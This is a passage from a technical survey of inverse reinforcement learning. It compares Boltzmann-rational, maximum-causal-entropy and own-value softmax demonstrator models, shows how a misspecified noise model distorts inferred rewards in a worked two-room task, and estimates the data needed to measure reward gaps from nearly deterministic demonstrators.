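Laidlaw and Dragan think the noise model failed because people repeat their mistakes. Suppose someone takes a longer route to work four days in a row. A model with independent errors still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, but an observer would expect the longer one. They propose a model in which a person picks a whole policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected return, and sticks to it, so each observed action changes the predictions for later ones. This model predicted the Overcooked players almost as well as the imitation model, using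 less than three minutes of play from each person and no other human data.

The experiment is good evidence against using the MCE model for these players, but it does not show whether people anticipate their own noise. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test a softmax over Q* or over the player's own Q-values, and both of these models also treat errors in the same state as independent. A person who always takes the second action in room A would look equally unlikely under all three. The test also assumed that players cared only about delivering soup, and each player had to adapt to a partner, which makes the Overcooked results harder to interpret than those from a task for one person.

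Experiments with games provide some indirect evidence. McKelvey and Palfrey reanalysed data from the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. If everyone is selfish and never errs, the first player should take at once, but people often pass. Researchers had attributed this to altruism, but McKelvey and Palfrey found that their equilibrium could explain it without altruism, since a player who expects the other to pass by mistake has a reason to pass too. The same choices can therefore support different conclusions about what people want, depending on the noise model, and the fit alone does not prove that the players anticipated errors.

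They also found some support for their model's prediction that people behave differently when the same game is laid out in a different sequence of decisions. Suppose, for example, that a person can pick one of three equally good prizes. Under all the models, they take the first prize a third of the time. If they instead choose between the first prize and a room that contains the other two, a Boltzmann-rational or own-value softmax demonstrator takes the first prize half the time, because the room is worth no more than one prize. An MCE demonstrator adds a bonus for the choice inside the room and still takes the first prize a third of the time. Sensitivity to layout therefore counts against the MCE model in tasks like this one, but it doesn't show whether a person anticipates mistakes.

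These two studies give little basis for choosing among the three models of people, because neither compares them directly on a single-person task with known payoffs, as the two-room test would. Without such a test for the people in question, an observer has little reason to rely on one noise model, but can at least calculate the rewards under all three to see which conclusions depend on the choice.

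## What goes wrong when the wrong noise model is used

An observer who calculates the rewards under both noisy models will find that the two answers differ in only one term. If the observer uses the same policy, the same β and the same V both times, then

r_Boltzmann(s,a) − r_MCE(s,a) = −(1/β) log max_b π(b|s)

This follows from the two inversion formulas. The right-hand side is the same for every action in a state. It is zero if the demonstrator always takes the same action there, and (log n)/β if the demonstrator chooses among n actions with equal probability. The Boltzmann reading therefore adds a bonus, relative to the MCE reading, for being in states where the demonstrator varies its actions.

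A maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) demonstrator is drawn to states with many near-optimal actions because it gets an entropy bonus there. The bonus is the amount by which a state's soft value exceeds the soft Q-value of its best action. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality has no such bonus in their model, so they attribute the attraction to higher reward in those states.

### When the difference does no harm

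A reward that depends only on the current state can change an agent's behaviour only by changing which states it prefers to reach. Both readings give the same value gaps if the task ends after one choice, as it does inside room A, or if the next state does not depend on the action. For example, a shopper who sees a new pair of products every day, whatever they bought the day before, collects the same future bonuses after either purchase.

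The bonus is also harmless if it is equal in every state and the agent cannot change the number of steps, because it then adds only a constant. In general, the two readings are equivalent when the expected total bonus from each state is the same under every policy. For example, if the two actions in room B gave 1.9 and −0.1, both rooms would have the same value gap and the same bonus, and the gap at the start would be the same under both readings.

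### Two misreadings in the two-room task

The actual rooms have different bonuses. For the MCE demonstrator with β = 1, the largest action probabilities give:

| State | Largest action probability | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.614 | 0.487 |
| Room A | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Room B | 0.5 | 0.693 |

Every episode passes through the start once, so the bonus there makes no difference. Room B's bonus is 0.566 larger than room A's. Going left is truly 0.1 better than going right, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that it is 0.466 worse (0.1 − 0.566 = −0.466). An agent that optimises the inferred reward therefore goes right and gets a true reward of 1.9 instead of 2.

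That agent loses little because the rooms are almost equally good. But if room B contained ten actions, each worth 0, its soft value would be log 10 = 2.303, compared with 2.127 for room A, and the MCE demonstrator would go right 54% of the time. The observer would conclude that going right is better by 0.176, and an agent that acted on this conclusion would get 0 instead of 2.

The error can also build up over time. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the demonstrator chooses between two rooms, then stays in the chosen room forever. In the first room, both actions give a reward of 1 at every step. In the second, one action gives 1.5 and the other gives −100. An agent that acts optimally gets a value of 10 in the first room and 15 in the second. An MCE demonstrator also receives an entropy bonus of 0.693 per step in the first room, which raises its value to 16.93, so it picks that room 85% of the time. An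 observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sends a new agent to the first room, where it gets a third less reward than it could have. The bonus is never more than (log n)/β per step, so it matters less when the real value gaps are large, but it can accumulate over many steps in a long task.

The opposite mistake is to correct for an entropy bonus that the demonstrator never valued. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes left with probability 0.525. An observer who assumes the MCE model thinks an entropy bonus of 0.566 favoured right, and so infers a gap of 0.1 + 0.566 = 0.666 in favour of left. The observer identifies the correct optimal action but greatly overestimates its margin. If both actions in room B paid 2.3, the true gap would be −0.3 and the inferred gap would be 0.266. The agent would then go left and get 2 instead of 2.3.

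In a task without chance or discounting, the log-policy is a reward that fits an MCE demonstrator, so an observer who assumes the MCE model ranks paths by how often the demonstrator takes them. When the reward in room B is 2.3, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has probability 0.375 of going left and then taking the first action. It takes each of the two paths through room B with probability 0.287, and log(0.375/0.287) is the inferred gap of 0.266. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality instead treats the most frequent action in each state as the best one.

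Both observers infer the wrong gap from an own-value softmax demonstrator. The demonstrator goes left with probability 0.465, so the Boltzmann observer infers a gap of −0.138, mistaking the demonstrator's caution about room A for a lower reward there. The MCE observer infers a gap of 0.428, which has the right sign but is more than four times too large.

### Which demonstrators can an observer safely misread?

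These examples depend on particular rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asks when an observer can use the wrong model and be sure of a good answer whatever the true reward is. Suppose the observer assumes model f but the demonstrator follows model g. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward R₁ for which

f(R₁) = g(R₂)

where R₂ is the true reward. The observer's model is robust to g if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever this equation holds. The paper uses two standards of equivalence: having the same optimal policies and having the same policy order. It also requires that the observer's model can reproduce every policy the demonstrator might show, and that the model would give an equivalent reward if it were correct.

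A lemma gives a practical test for robustness. The model f is robust to g exactly when, for every reward R, a g-demonstrator with reward R behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to R. The demonstrator may act as if it had a different reward, as long as the difference doesn't matter for the intended use.

Theorem 3.1 shows that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and, in every state, its most frequent actions are the optimal ones. This is because the observer assigns the most frequent actions an advantage of zero and every rarer action a negative advantage.

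The demonstrator from an earlier section that errs at a fixed rate meets this condition if it breaks ties evenly. It takes the inferior action with probability 0.119 both at the start and in room A, and it uses the two actions in room B equally often. Interpreting this behavior as Boltzmann-rational gives the correct optimal policy, which is to go left, take the first action in room A and take either action in room B. But it also gives a gap of 2 at the start, where the true gap is 0.1. The inferred reward makes going right just as bad as going left and taking the second action, although their true totals are 1.9 and 0. This reward would again mislead the robot that cannot tell the actions in room A apart.

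If the same demonstrator always took the first action in room B except when it erred, the theorem's condition would fail. The observer would see the first action with frequency 0.881 and infer a gap of 2 between the two actions, even though they are equally good.

MCE demonstrators are outside the safe class because they may take an inferior action most often, as they do at the start of the two-room task. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still read them correctly in some cases. If the reward in room B were 1 instead of 1.9, the MCE demonstrator would go left 61% of the time, and the observer would correctly infer that left is better. The theorem implies only that the observer cannot rely on this without knowing something about the reward.

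The paper gives no equally simple condition for recovering the optimal policies when the observer assumes the MCE model, because its authors found no intuitive one. The rule about paths supplies one for tasks without chance or discounting: from each state, the demonstrator's most frequent paths must be the optimal ones. A demonstrator can fail this condition even if it usually takes the optimal action. Suppose room B has ten equally good actions, each with a reward of 2.3, and the demonstrator errs at the fixed rate. It goes right 88.1% of the time, but those visits are split among ten paths, each with probability 0.088. The path through the first action in room A has probability 0.105, so an observer who assumes MCE wrongly infers that left is better. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that right is better.

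Theorem 3.3 shows that even the maximally supportive model of an optimal demonstrator is not robust to any error. This model assigns two rewards the same behaviour exactly when they have the same optimal policies. A demonstrator that behaves differently from the model for some reward must therefore look like an optimal demonstrator with different best actions. An example is the person who takes the first action in room B out of habit.

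### Errors in the assumed β

Recovering the correct policy order is a stricter standard, and an observer using either noisy model meets it only if the model is right except perhaps for its parameter value. By Theorem 3.2, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the correct order exactly when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different β. Theorem 3.4 gives the same result for the MCE model, with the entropy weight α in place of β.

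An observer who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator misjudges every value gap by the same factor. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, the inferred gaps are half their true size. For an MCE demonstrator, the same mistake halves the weight the observer places on entropy, so the inferred rewards are also half as large, up to shaping. Halving both the rewards and the entropy weight leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, so the smaller rewards fit that behaviour perfectly and rank every policy correctly.

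The theorems allow β to differ between reward functions, so a demonstrator may be more careful when it has more at stake overall, but they require β to be the same in every state. If a demonstrator had β = 20 at the start and β = 1 in the rooms, its log-odds at the start would be 20 × 0.1 = 2. It would behave exactly like the demonstrator with a fixed error rate, and an observer who assumed a single β would make the same mistake about the policy order.

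An observer who already knows some of the rewards cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling all of them. Suppose the observer of an MCE demonstrator knows every reward in the two-room task except the one in room B, and assumes β = 0.5 when the true value is 1. The observer calculates a soft value of 2.627 for room A and a bonus of 1.386 for room B, and has to explain log-odds of −0.466 at the start. The observer therefore infers a reward of 2.17 in room B, which makes going right look better than going left. With an assumed β of 2, the estimate is 1.896, very close to the true reward.

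This does not contradict Theorem 3.4, because the observer's model can no longer reproduce the demonstrator's whole policy. With β = 0.5, it predicts that the demonstrator takes the first action in room A 73% of the time, but the true figure is 88%. An observer who fits only the choice at the start would miss this error, but checking the fit in room A would reveal it and let the observer correct β there.

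### Measuring the size of the error

Testing only for equivalence treats a slightly wrong inferred reward the same as a useless one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore ask whether the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards always stays below some threshold ε. The table gives this distance for the misreadings above. The last column shows how much true return an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward, as a share of the range of true returns.

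| Demonstrator | Observer assumes | True gap, left minus right | Inferred gap | STARC distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | Boltzmann | 0.1 | −0.466 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Own-value softmax | Boltzmann | 0.1 | −0.138 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Boltzmann | MCE | 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Boltzmann, room B pays 2.3 | MCE | −0.3 | 0.266 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Fixed error rate | Boltzmann | 0.1 | 2 | 0.36 | 0% |
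| MCE, room B has ten actions worth 0 | Boltzmann | 2 | −0.176 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |

An inferred reward can give the wrong optimal action even at a small distance from the true reward, and can give the right one at a fairly large distance. The distance limits the loss from switching between any two policies, not just switches involving the optimal one. The reward inferred from the demonstrator with a fixed error rate is 0.36 from the true reward because it ranks the non-optimal policies badly.

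Skalse and Abate show that, for the noisy models, the distance between the inferred and true rewards always stays within ε if and only if the demonstrator behaves as the assumed model would under some reward at most ε away from the true one. When ε is small, that reward can differ from the true one by up to about 2ε times the length of the standardised reward, in addition to any shaping, S′-redistribution and scaling, which don't affect the distance. (The paper's formula gives half that, apparently because it omits the factor of one half in the definition of the distance.) The optimal model can't guarantee a distance within ε for any demonstrator once ε is small enough, because even when the model is correct, rewards that are far apart can fit the same behaviour. In the two-room task, this happens for any ε below 0.83.

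The exact condition is hard to apply to a real person, so Skalse and Abate also study small errors in general. They prove that if the demonstrator's policy can be any policy within a small distance δ of the one the model predicts, no continuous model can guarantee a STARC distance below any threshold less than 1. Both noisy models are continuous. The proof uses rewards that give different policies nearly equal value. For example, if all the two-room rewards are divided by 1,000, a softmax demonstrator takes the first action in room A with probability 0.5005. If their signs are then reversed, the probability is 0.4995. The two policies are almost identical, but the two sets of rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

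Excluding tiny rewards does not solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without making the demonstrator care more about its choices. But this failure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single such pair of rewards anywhere in the space is enough to break the guarantee, and an observer can see when a demonstrator is choosing almost at random. In the two-room task, where the demonstrator clearly prefers the first action in room A, changing its probability of going left from 0.525 to 0.515 changes the inferred reward by less than 0.01.

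Errors in the discount or the transition probabilities are more serious. For the reasons given earlier, even a tiny error in either rules out guaranteeing a distance below 0.5 under all three models. An observer would get a distance of 0.5 by reporting a reward of zero, so a guarantee at that level is useless. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future cover a fairly large range. By contrast, their theorems allow an error of any size in β.

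### A more optimistic result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked the same question and reached a more hopeful answer. They describe the reward with parameters θ, and the observer chooses the values that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters, and human-model error as the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one.

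Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, a demonstrator can be almost identical to the assumed model and still lead the observer to infer badly wrong reward parameters. Such a demonstrator exists for any dataset and any assumed model. In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and a demonstrator whose reward parameter θ is close to 0 prefers low actions but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. If the dataset contains only the action 1, the observer infers a θ close to 1. The interval is so narrow that it hardly affects the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the assumed model. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to coincide exactly with the actions in the dataset.

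Their main theorem excludes these constructions by assuming strong log-concavity. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average KL divergence

where the average is over the states that the demonstrator visits, and the models are compared at the true parameters. With unlimited data, a short argument shows why. The estimated parameters fit the data at least as well as the true ones do, and the curvature means that a large difference between them would produce a large difference in fit. But the true parameters fit worse than a perfect model by only the KL divergence, and the estimate cannot fit better than a perfect model. (The published proof takes a different route, and one of its steps averages over actions chosen under the estimated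 parameters, although the data come from the true ones.)

In the two-room task, the bound is almost exact, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality while watching the MCE demonstrator still picks the wrong corridor. When only the reward in room B is unknown, the observer estimates it as 2.466 instead of 1.9, a squared error of 0.321. At the start, where the two models differ, the KL divergence is only 0.039 and the curvature between the two values is at least 0.237, so the bound is 0.331.

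Strong log-concavity is also a demanding condition. The authors' intuition is that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows, it should not become more attractive again later. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they also give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is low or high but not in between. As they state it, the condition must hold in every state, so it fails wherever behaviour does not depend on θ, as when the choice in room A does not depend on the reward in room B. The proof requires the curvature only on average over the data, so a weaker condition would be enough.

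Even where the condition holds, c can be very small. For a single softmax choice with β = 1 and an unknown gap between 0 and 4, the curvature falls to 0.018 at a gap of 4, where 2/c is about 113. Further results bound the KL divergence when the demonstrator misjudges the transition probabilities or discounts too steeply. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 3 and γ = 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 750, although the KL divergence of a five-action policy from a uniform one is at most log 5, or about 1.6.

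The experiments are better evidence that moderate errors can be manageable. In three gridworlds, simulated demonstrators could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward. Moves had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted. The observer inferred the reward at the goal on the assumption that demonstrators had neither bias. Larger biases led to larger errors, but small divergences in policy always came with small errors in the inferred reward.

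The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and the simulated demonstrators either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers shifted the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy.

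In all these experiments, the observer estimated a single number and knew everything else about the reward. This rules out shaping, which causes the worst errors in the results on discounts and transition probabilities. The experiments also do not test what happens when the observer confuses the two noisy models. The paper treats maximum-entropy behaviour and Boltzmann rationality as the same, and both its simulated gridworld demonstrators and its observer use soft Q-values. A wrong noise model did much more damage in the experiment by Chan and colleagues, which had 64 candidate rewards.

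### The dispute about distance

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to this work. They argue that squared distance is a poor guide to whether two rewards rank policies alike. The work also assumes that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. Finally, they call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that the work leaves mostly unexamined. They repeated these objections in their longer paper later in 2024.

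The criticism about log-concavity is a little harsh, given that Hong and colleagues offer an intuition, a counterexample and several experiments. They also list all three points as limitations. They deliberately set aside reward ambiguity as a separate question from the accuracy of the human model, but the two are hard to separate. A small error in the discount, which is harmless when the observer knows the reward except for one number, can be disastrous when the observer is free to choose a potential.

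Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters because people often infer a reward in order to use it in a new environment. Some environments magnify even a tiny error in the reward, so no general limit on the loss is possible. STARC distances avoid this difficulty by fixing the transition probabilities and the discount. A STARC distance of zero therefore guarantees nothing once the transition probabilities change, while exactly correct parameters still give the right reward.

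Which measure is better depends on what the observer already knows. If only the position of a landing pad is unknown, the distance between the estimated and true positions is a sensible measure of error, and scaling and shaping are not a concern. If the observer has to infer every reward in a task, squared distance mostly reflects the arbitrary choice of V.

Hong and colleagues suggested EPIC, an earlier distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scaling, as a possible improvement. Skalse and Abate reject it for this purpose because it is sensitive to S′-redistribution. Two rewards that produce identical behaviour under all three demonstrator models can be almost 1 apart in EPIC distance, so even an observer with the right model could not guarantee a small error.

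## Recovering rewards from nearly deterministic demonstrators

An observer estimates value gaps from how often a noisy demonstrator makes mistakes, and a nearly deterministic demonstrator makes few. How often it makes a mistake in a given choice depends only on β times the value gap. A demonstrator is nearly deterministic when this product is large in most of its choices, either because β is large (little noise) or because the value gaps are large.

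If the observer knows the policy exactly, it doesn't matter how rare the mistakes are. The log-odds in room A are 2β, and dividing them by β gives a gap of 2 whether β is 1 or 1,000. Both noisy models therefore have the same invariance partition at every finite β. The behaviour stops depending on the sizes of the gaps only in the noiseless limit, where the infinitely many classes of the two-room task merge into the 27 classes of the maximally supportive optimal demonstrator.

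An observer with a finite record loses this information gradually as β grows, because the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with β times the gap. In room A, the demonstrator takes the second action with probability 0.119 at β = 1, about 4.5 times in 100,000 at β = 5, and about twice in a billion at β = 10.

### How many visits it takes to measure a gap

Suppose the demonstrator makes n independent choices in room A and takes the second action with probability p. The observed frequency of that action has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in the frequency changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, so the log-odds have a standard error of 1/√(np(1−p)). Dividing by β gives

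standard error of the gap = 1 / (β√(np(1−p)))

The table shows how many visits the observer needs for a standard error of 0.1, which is 5% of the true gap.

| β | Probability of the second action | Visits needed | Expected mistakes in those visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 950 | 114 |
| 1.2 | 0.083 | 910 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.000045 | 88,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 485 million | 1 |

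Too much noise also makes the reward gap hard to recover. At β = 0.1 the demonstrator chooses almost at random, taking the second action 45.0% of the time with a gap of 2 and 45.3% of the time with a gap of 1.9. The observer needs a very long record to tell these frequencies apart. At β = 5 the same two gaps give mistake rates of 4.5 and 7.5 in 100,000, which is a large relative difference. Four mistakes are then enough to distinguish the gaps, but the observer has to wait a long time for them.

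The standard error is smallest when (x/2)·tanh(x/2) = 1, where x is β times the gap. This gives x ≈ 2.4, so the best β is about 2.4 divided by the gap, or 1.2 for room A. At that β, the demonstrator errs in about 8% of its choices.

No single β suits every choice in a task. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the gap of 0.1 at the start is easiest to measure at β = 24, but the demonstrator would then make a mistake in room A only about once in 10²¹ visits. At β = 1.2, which is best for room A, the observer needs about 110,000 starts to measure the gap at the start to within 5%.

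The formula for the standard error is a large-sample approximation, so the last two rows of the table are rough. A record with four expected mistakes has a 2% chance of containing none, and a record with one expected mistake has a 37% chance.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the same dependence on p from a more general argument. Their bounds for MCE demonstrators depend on how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best estimate. If the gap in room A is the only unknown, this curvature is βp(1−p), and their asymptotic formula for the error reduces to the one above. Their guarantee for finite records applies only beyond a minimum length, which in room A grows in proportion to 1/(p(1−p)), so the record must be long enough for the observer to expect some mistakes. They also prove that, for long records, no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.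 The observer can therefore avoid needing an exponentially long record only with information from elsewhere, not with a better algorithm.

A statistical guarantee can hide this problem if it gives little weight to rare actions. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) estimate an MCE demonstrator's policy by penalized maximum likelihood, then calculate a reward from the policy's logarithm, using least squares to choose among the rewards that fit. Their bounds limit the average squared error in the reward, weighting each action by how often the demonstrator takes it. At β = 5, an error of 10 in the reward of the second action in room A would add only 10² × 0.000045 = 0.0045 to the average in that room, so an observer could easily satisfy such a bound and still know almost nothing about the gap.

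### Actions that are missing from the record

At β = 5, a record of 1,000 visits to room A has a 96% chance of containing no mistakes. The simplest estimate of the policy, which Cao and colleagues use, divides the number of times the demonstrator takes an action by the number of visits to the state. This estimate converges to the true policy as the record grows, but if the record contains no mistakes, it gives the second action a probability of zero, which makes the inferred gap infinite.

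Maximum likelihood estimation has the same problem. A larger gap always makes a record with no mistakes slightly more likely, so a search for the reward that maximizes likelihood keeps increasing the gap until it reaches a limit or the programmer stops the search.

A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count before calculating the frequencies. This treats a missing action as rare, but the observer still has to decide how rare. For 1,000 visits without a mistake at β = 5, the constant determines the answer:

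| Constant added to each count | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 0.000001 | 4.14 |

The estimate also depends on the number of visits observed. With a constant of 1, it is 0.92 after 100 faultless visits and 1.84 after 10,000. A demonstrator with a true gap of 1,000 would produce the same estimates.

A Bayesian observer gets a finite estimate, but it depends largely on the prior. With a uniform prior on the reward gap from 0 to 10, the posterior mean after 1,000 faultless visits is 5.7. If the prior extends to 100, the mean is 50.7. The data rule out small gaps but barely distinguish between larger ones.

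The record does support a lower limit. If the demonstrator took the second action with a probability above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes in n visits. The observer can therefore be fairly confident that the gap is at least about

(1/β) log(n/3)

which is 1.16 for 1,000 visits at β = 5. There is no corresponding upper limit. If β increases while n stays the same, the lower limit falls towards zero, until the observer knows only that the second action is no better than the first. This is the condition that defines the feasible set for an optimal demonstrator.

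Missing actions can also hide whole parts of the environment. At β = 100, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator goes right about once in 22,000 episodes, so the observer rarely sees room B. The demonstrator's choices there are very informative, because even a tiny difference between the two actions would make it strongly prefer one, but observing four visits would take about 88,000 episodes.

### When small errors in the policy matter

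A demonstrator's rare mistakes are easy to confuse with other rare events. Suppose the observer's equipment records the wrong action one time in 1,000. At β = 1, this lowers the inferred gap in room A from 2 to 1.99. At β = 5, false records outnumber real mistakes by about 22 to 1, and the inferred gap falls to 1.37. A true gap of 100 would give an inferred gap of 1.38, so a longer record would not help the observer distinguish a true gap of 2 from one of 100. A demonstrator that occasionally presses the wrong button by accident would cause the same problem.

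The formula for the noise also matters more here, because the softmax and probit models differ most on rare mistakes. If we match the two models at a mistake rate of 11.9%, as before, a rate of 4.5 in 100,000 implies a gap of 2 under the softmax with β = 5 but 1.33 under the corresponding probit model. Even a record with many mistakes gives the right gap only if the observer models the extreme tail of the noise correctly.

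Skalse and Abate show that an observer with a slightly wrong policy can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward exactly when the demonstrator model assigns clearly different policies to rewards that are far apart. They point out that estimating a policy from samples also introduces small errors, so the condition matters even if the observer has the right model.

The noisy models fail this condition for the tiny rewards described earlier, under which a demonstrator chooses almost at random. They also fail it when behaviour is nearly deterministic, although the demonstrator's preferences are then very clear. Consider two rewards for the two-room task:

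- The first has a gap of 2 at the start and 20 in room A.
- The second has a gap of 20 at the start and 2 in room A.

Both actions in room B are equally good under either reward. At β = 5, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator almost always goes left and takes the first action in room A under both rewards. No action probability differs by more than 0.000046 between the two rewards, yet their STARC distance is 0.77.

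An observer who only wants an optimal policy for this building can ignore the difference between the two rewards. It matters to someone choosing between a robot that sometimes takes the wrong corridor and one that sometimes presses the wrong button in room A. Pressing the wrong button is ten times as bad as taking the wrong corridor under the first reward, and a tenth as bad under the second.

Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to rule out unlikely pairs like these. This can help if the observer knows something about the gaps, for example that none is more than twice as large as another. But the true reward has to be in the restricted set, and a nearly deterministic demonstrator gives the observer little evidence of whether it is.

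### Why the sizes of the gaps disappear suddenly

The partition stays the same at every finite β and changes at the limit. Any continuous model would have to change in the same way, not only the softmax, because a continuous model that ignores the scale of rewards gives every reward the same policy (Skalse and Abate's Proposition 61, discussed earlier). The two noisy models therefore stay sensitive to scale at every finite β and lose that sensitivity only at the limit.

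However large β is, some rewards therefore produce behaviour that is not nearly deterministic. If the gap in room A is 1/β, a demonstrator takes the inferior action 27% of the time, whether β is 1 or a million, while an optimal demonstrator never takes it. As β grows, behaviour under each reward approaches optimal behaviour, but no single β makes behaviour close to optimal under every reward.

The related Proposition 60 concerns a model under which two rewards would give the same behaviour exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. An observer would then learn the policy order without having to worry about scale. Skalse and Abate prove that if such a model is continuous, it cannot produce every policy that uses all actions. They explain informally that the rewards have one dimension too few. In the two-room task, a policy is described by three log-odds, one for each state. Three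 value gaps can match them, but if the gaps' common scale has no effect, only two independent numbers are left.

Proposition 61 further implies that the model in Proposition 60 cannot exist in any task where different rewards rank policies differently. The model would ignore scale, so it would have to give every reward the same policy.

Skalse and Abate mention one way around these results, though they find it somewhat unnatural. A model could be sensitive to scale for rewards near zero but not for larger ones. For example, a demonstrator might have β = 1 when its largest gap is at most 2, and otherwise have β equal to 2 divided by that gap. It would then take the second action in room A 11.9% of the time whenever the gap there was at least 2 and was the largest in the task. Such a demonstrator never becomes nearly deterministic, however large the gaps are. An observer who knew this rule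 could recover the ratios between large gaps but not their sizes.

### Ties as the noise vanishes

The two noisy demonstrators can approach different optimal policies. Suppose both actions in room B give 2 instead of 1.9, so that going left and going right are equally good. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator then goes left with probability 1/2 at every β. The MCE demonstrator goes left with probability 0.362 at β = 1, and this probability approaches 1/3 as β grows.

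This happens because room B offers two optimal ways to continue and room A only one. When β is large, the soft value of room B exceeds that of room A by almost exactly (log 2)/β. This difference shrinks to zero as β grows, but the softmax multiplies it by β, so the log-odds of going right remain at log 2. The demonstrator spreads its choices evenly over the three optimal paths, two of which start by going right.

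Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe this limit for any task with finitely many states and actions. They consider an agent that pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy. As the weight of the penalty goes to zero, the agent's policy approaches the optimal policy with the smallest total penalty. With a uniform reference policy, this is the optimal policy with the most entropy. In the example, an optimal agent that goes left with probability q has a total entropy of

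H(q) + (1 − q) log 2

where H(q) is the entropy of the choice at the start. The total is largest at q = 1/3, where it is log 3 = 1.099. At q = 1/2 it is only 1.040.

Belomestny and colleagues remark that, as the entropy weight goes to zero, the softmax policy approaches a uniform choice among the best actions. This is true in room B, where nothing follows the choice, but not at the start. Jhaveri and colleagues show how to get a uniform choice everywhere. The agent calculates its soft Q-values with a much smaller entropy weight than it uses to choose actions, and the ratio of the two weights also goes to zero. Room B's advantage then shrinks faster than the softmax magnifies it, and the agent goes left half the time.

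An observer who knows the payoffs can also use the tie to test for an MCE demonstrator. About 70 starts are enough to distinguish a probability of 1/2 from 1/3. However, the own-value softmax demonstrator also approaches 1/2, and a noiseless optimal demonstrator can break ties in any way. The frequencies at a tie are therefore informative only if the observer already knows that one of the softmax models applies.

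The wrong noise model distorts the inferred rewards less as β grows. The Boltzmann and MCE readings of a policy differ by at most (log n)/β in a state with n actions. In the tie example with β = 10, an observer who reads the MCE demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational infers that going right is better by 0.069, although the two moves are equally good. An error of this size matters only for close decisions. With the original reward of 1.9 in room B, the MCE demonstrator goes right more often than left when β is below about 6.9.

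*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the reward an MCE demonstrator loses through its own noise falls exponentially as the entropy weight shrinks, at a rate that depends on the task. In the original two-room task, the loss at large β is roughly 0.2·exp(−0.1β), and most of it comes from going right. The smallest gap in the task sets the rate. The demonstrator's behaviour in room A becomes uninformative about the gap there long before its choice of corridor becomes nearly optimal.

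### How to recognise the problem and get better data

Several signs suggest that a record says little about the sizes of the gaps:

- Many actions have a count of zero in states that the demonstrator visits often.
- The inferred gaps change a lot when the observer changes the smoothing constant, the prior or the limit on rewards.
- Doubling the inferred reward hardly affects the fit. With 1,000 faultless visits to room A at β = 5, a gap of 4 makes the record only 1.05 times as likely as a gap of 2.
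- The few mistakes in the record are about as common where they are expensive as where they are cheap. They may then be accidents or recording errors.

An observer who cannot collect more data can report a set of rewards instead of a single one. For each missing action, the set includes every gap above the lower limit. This is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, and it shows which other conclusions depend on the prior.

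If the observer can change the task, making the choice harder is much more informative than watching the same choice more times. Suppose a demonstrator with β = 10 receives an extra reward of 1.9 for taking the second action in room A. The gap falls from 2 to 0.1, and the demonstrator takes the second action 27% of the time. About 130 visits then measure the remaining gap with a standard error of 0.02. Without the extra reward, the observer would need 485 million visits for a standard error of 0.1.

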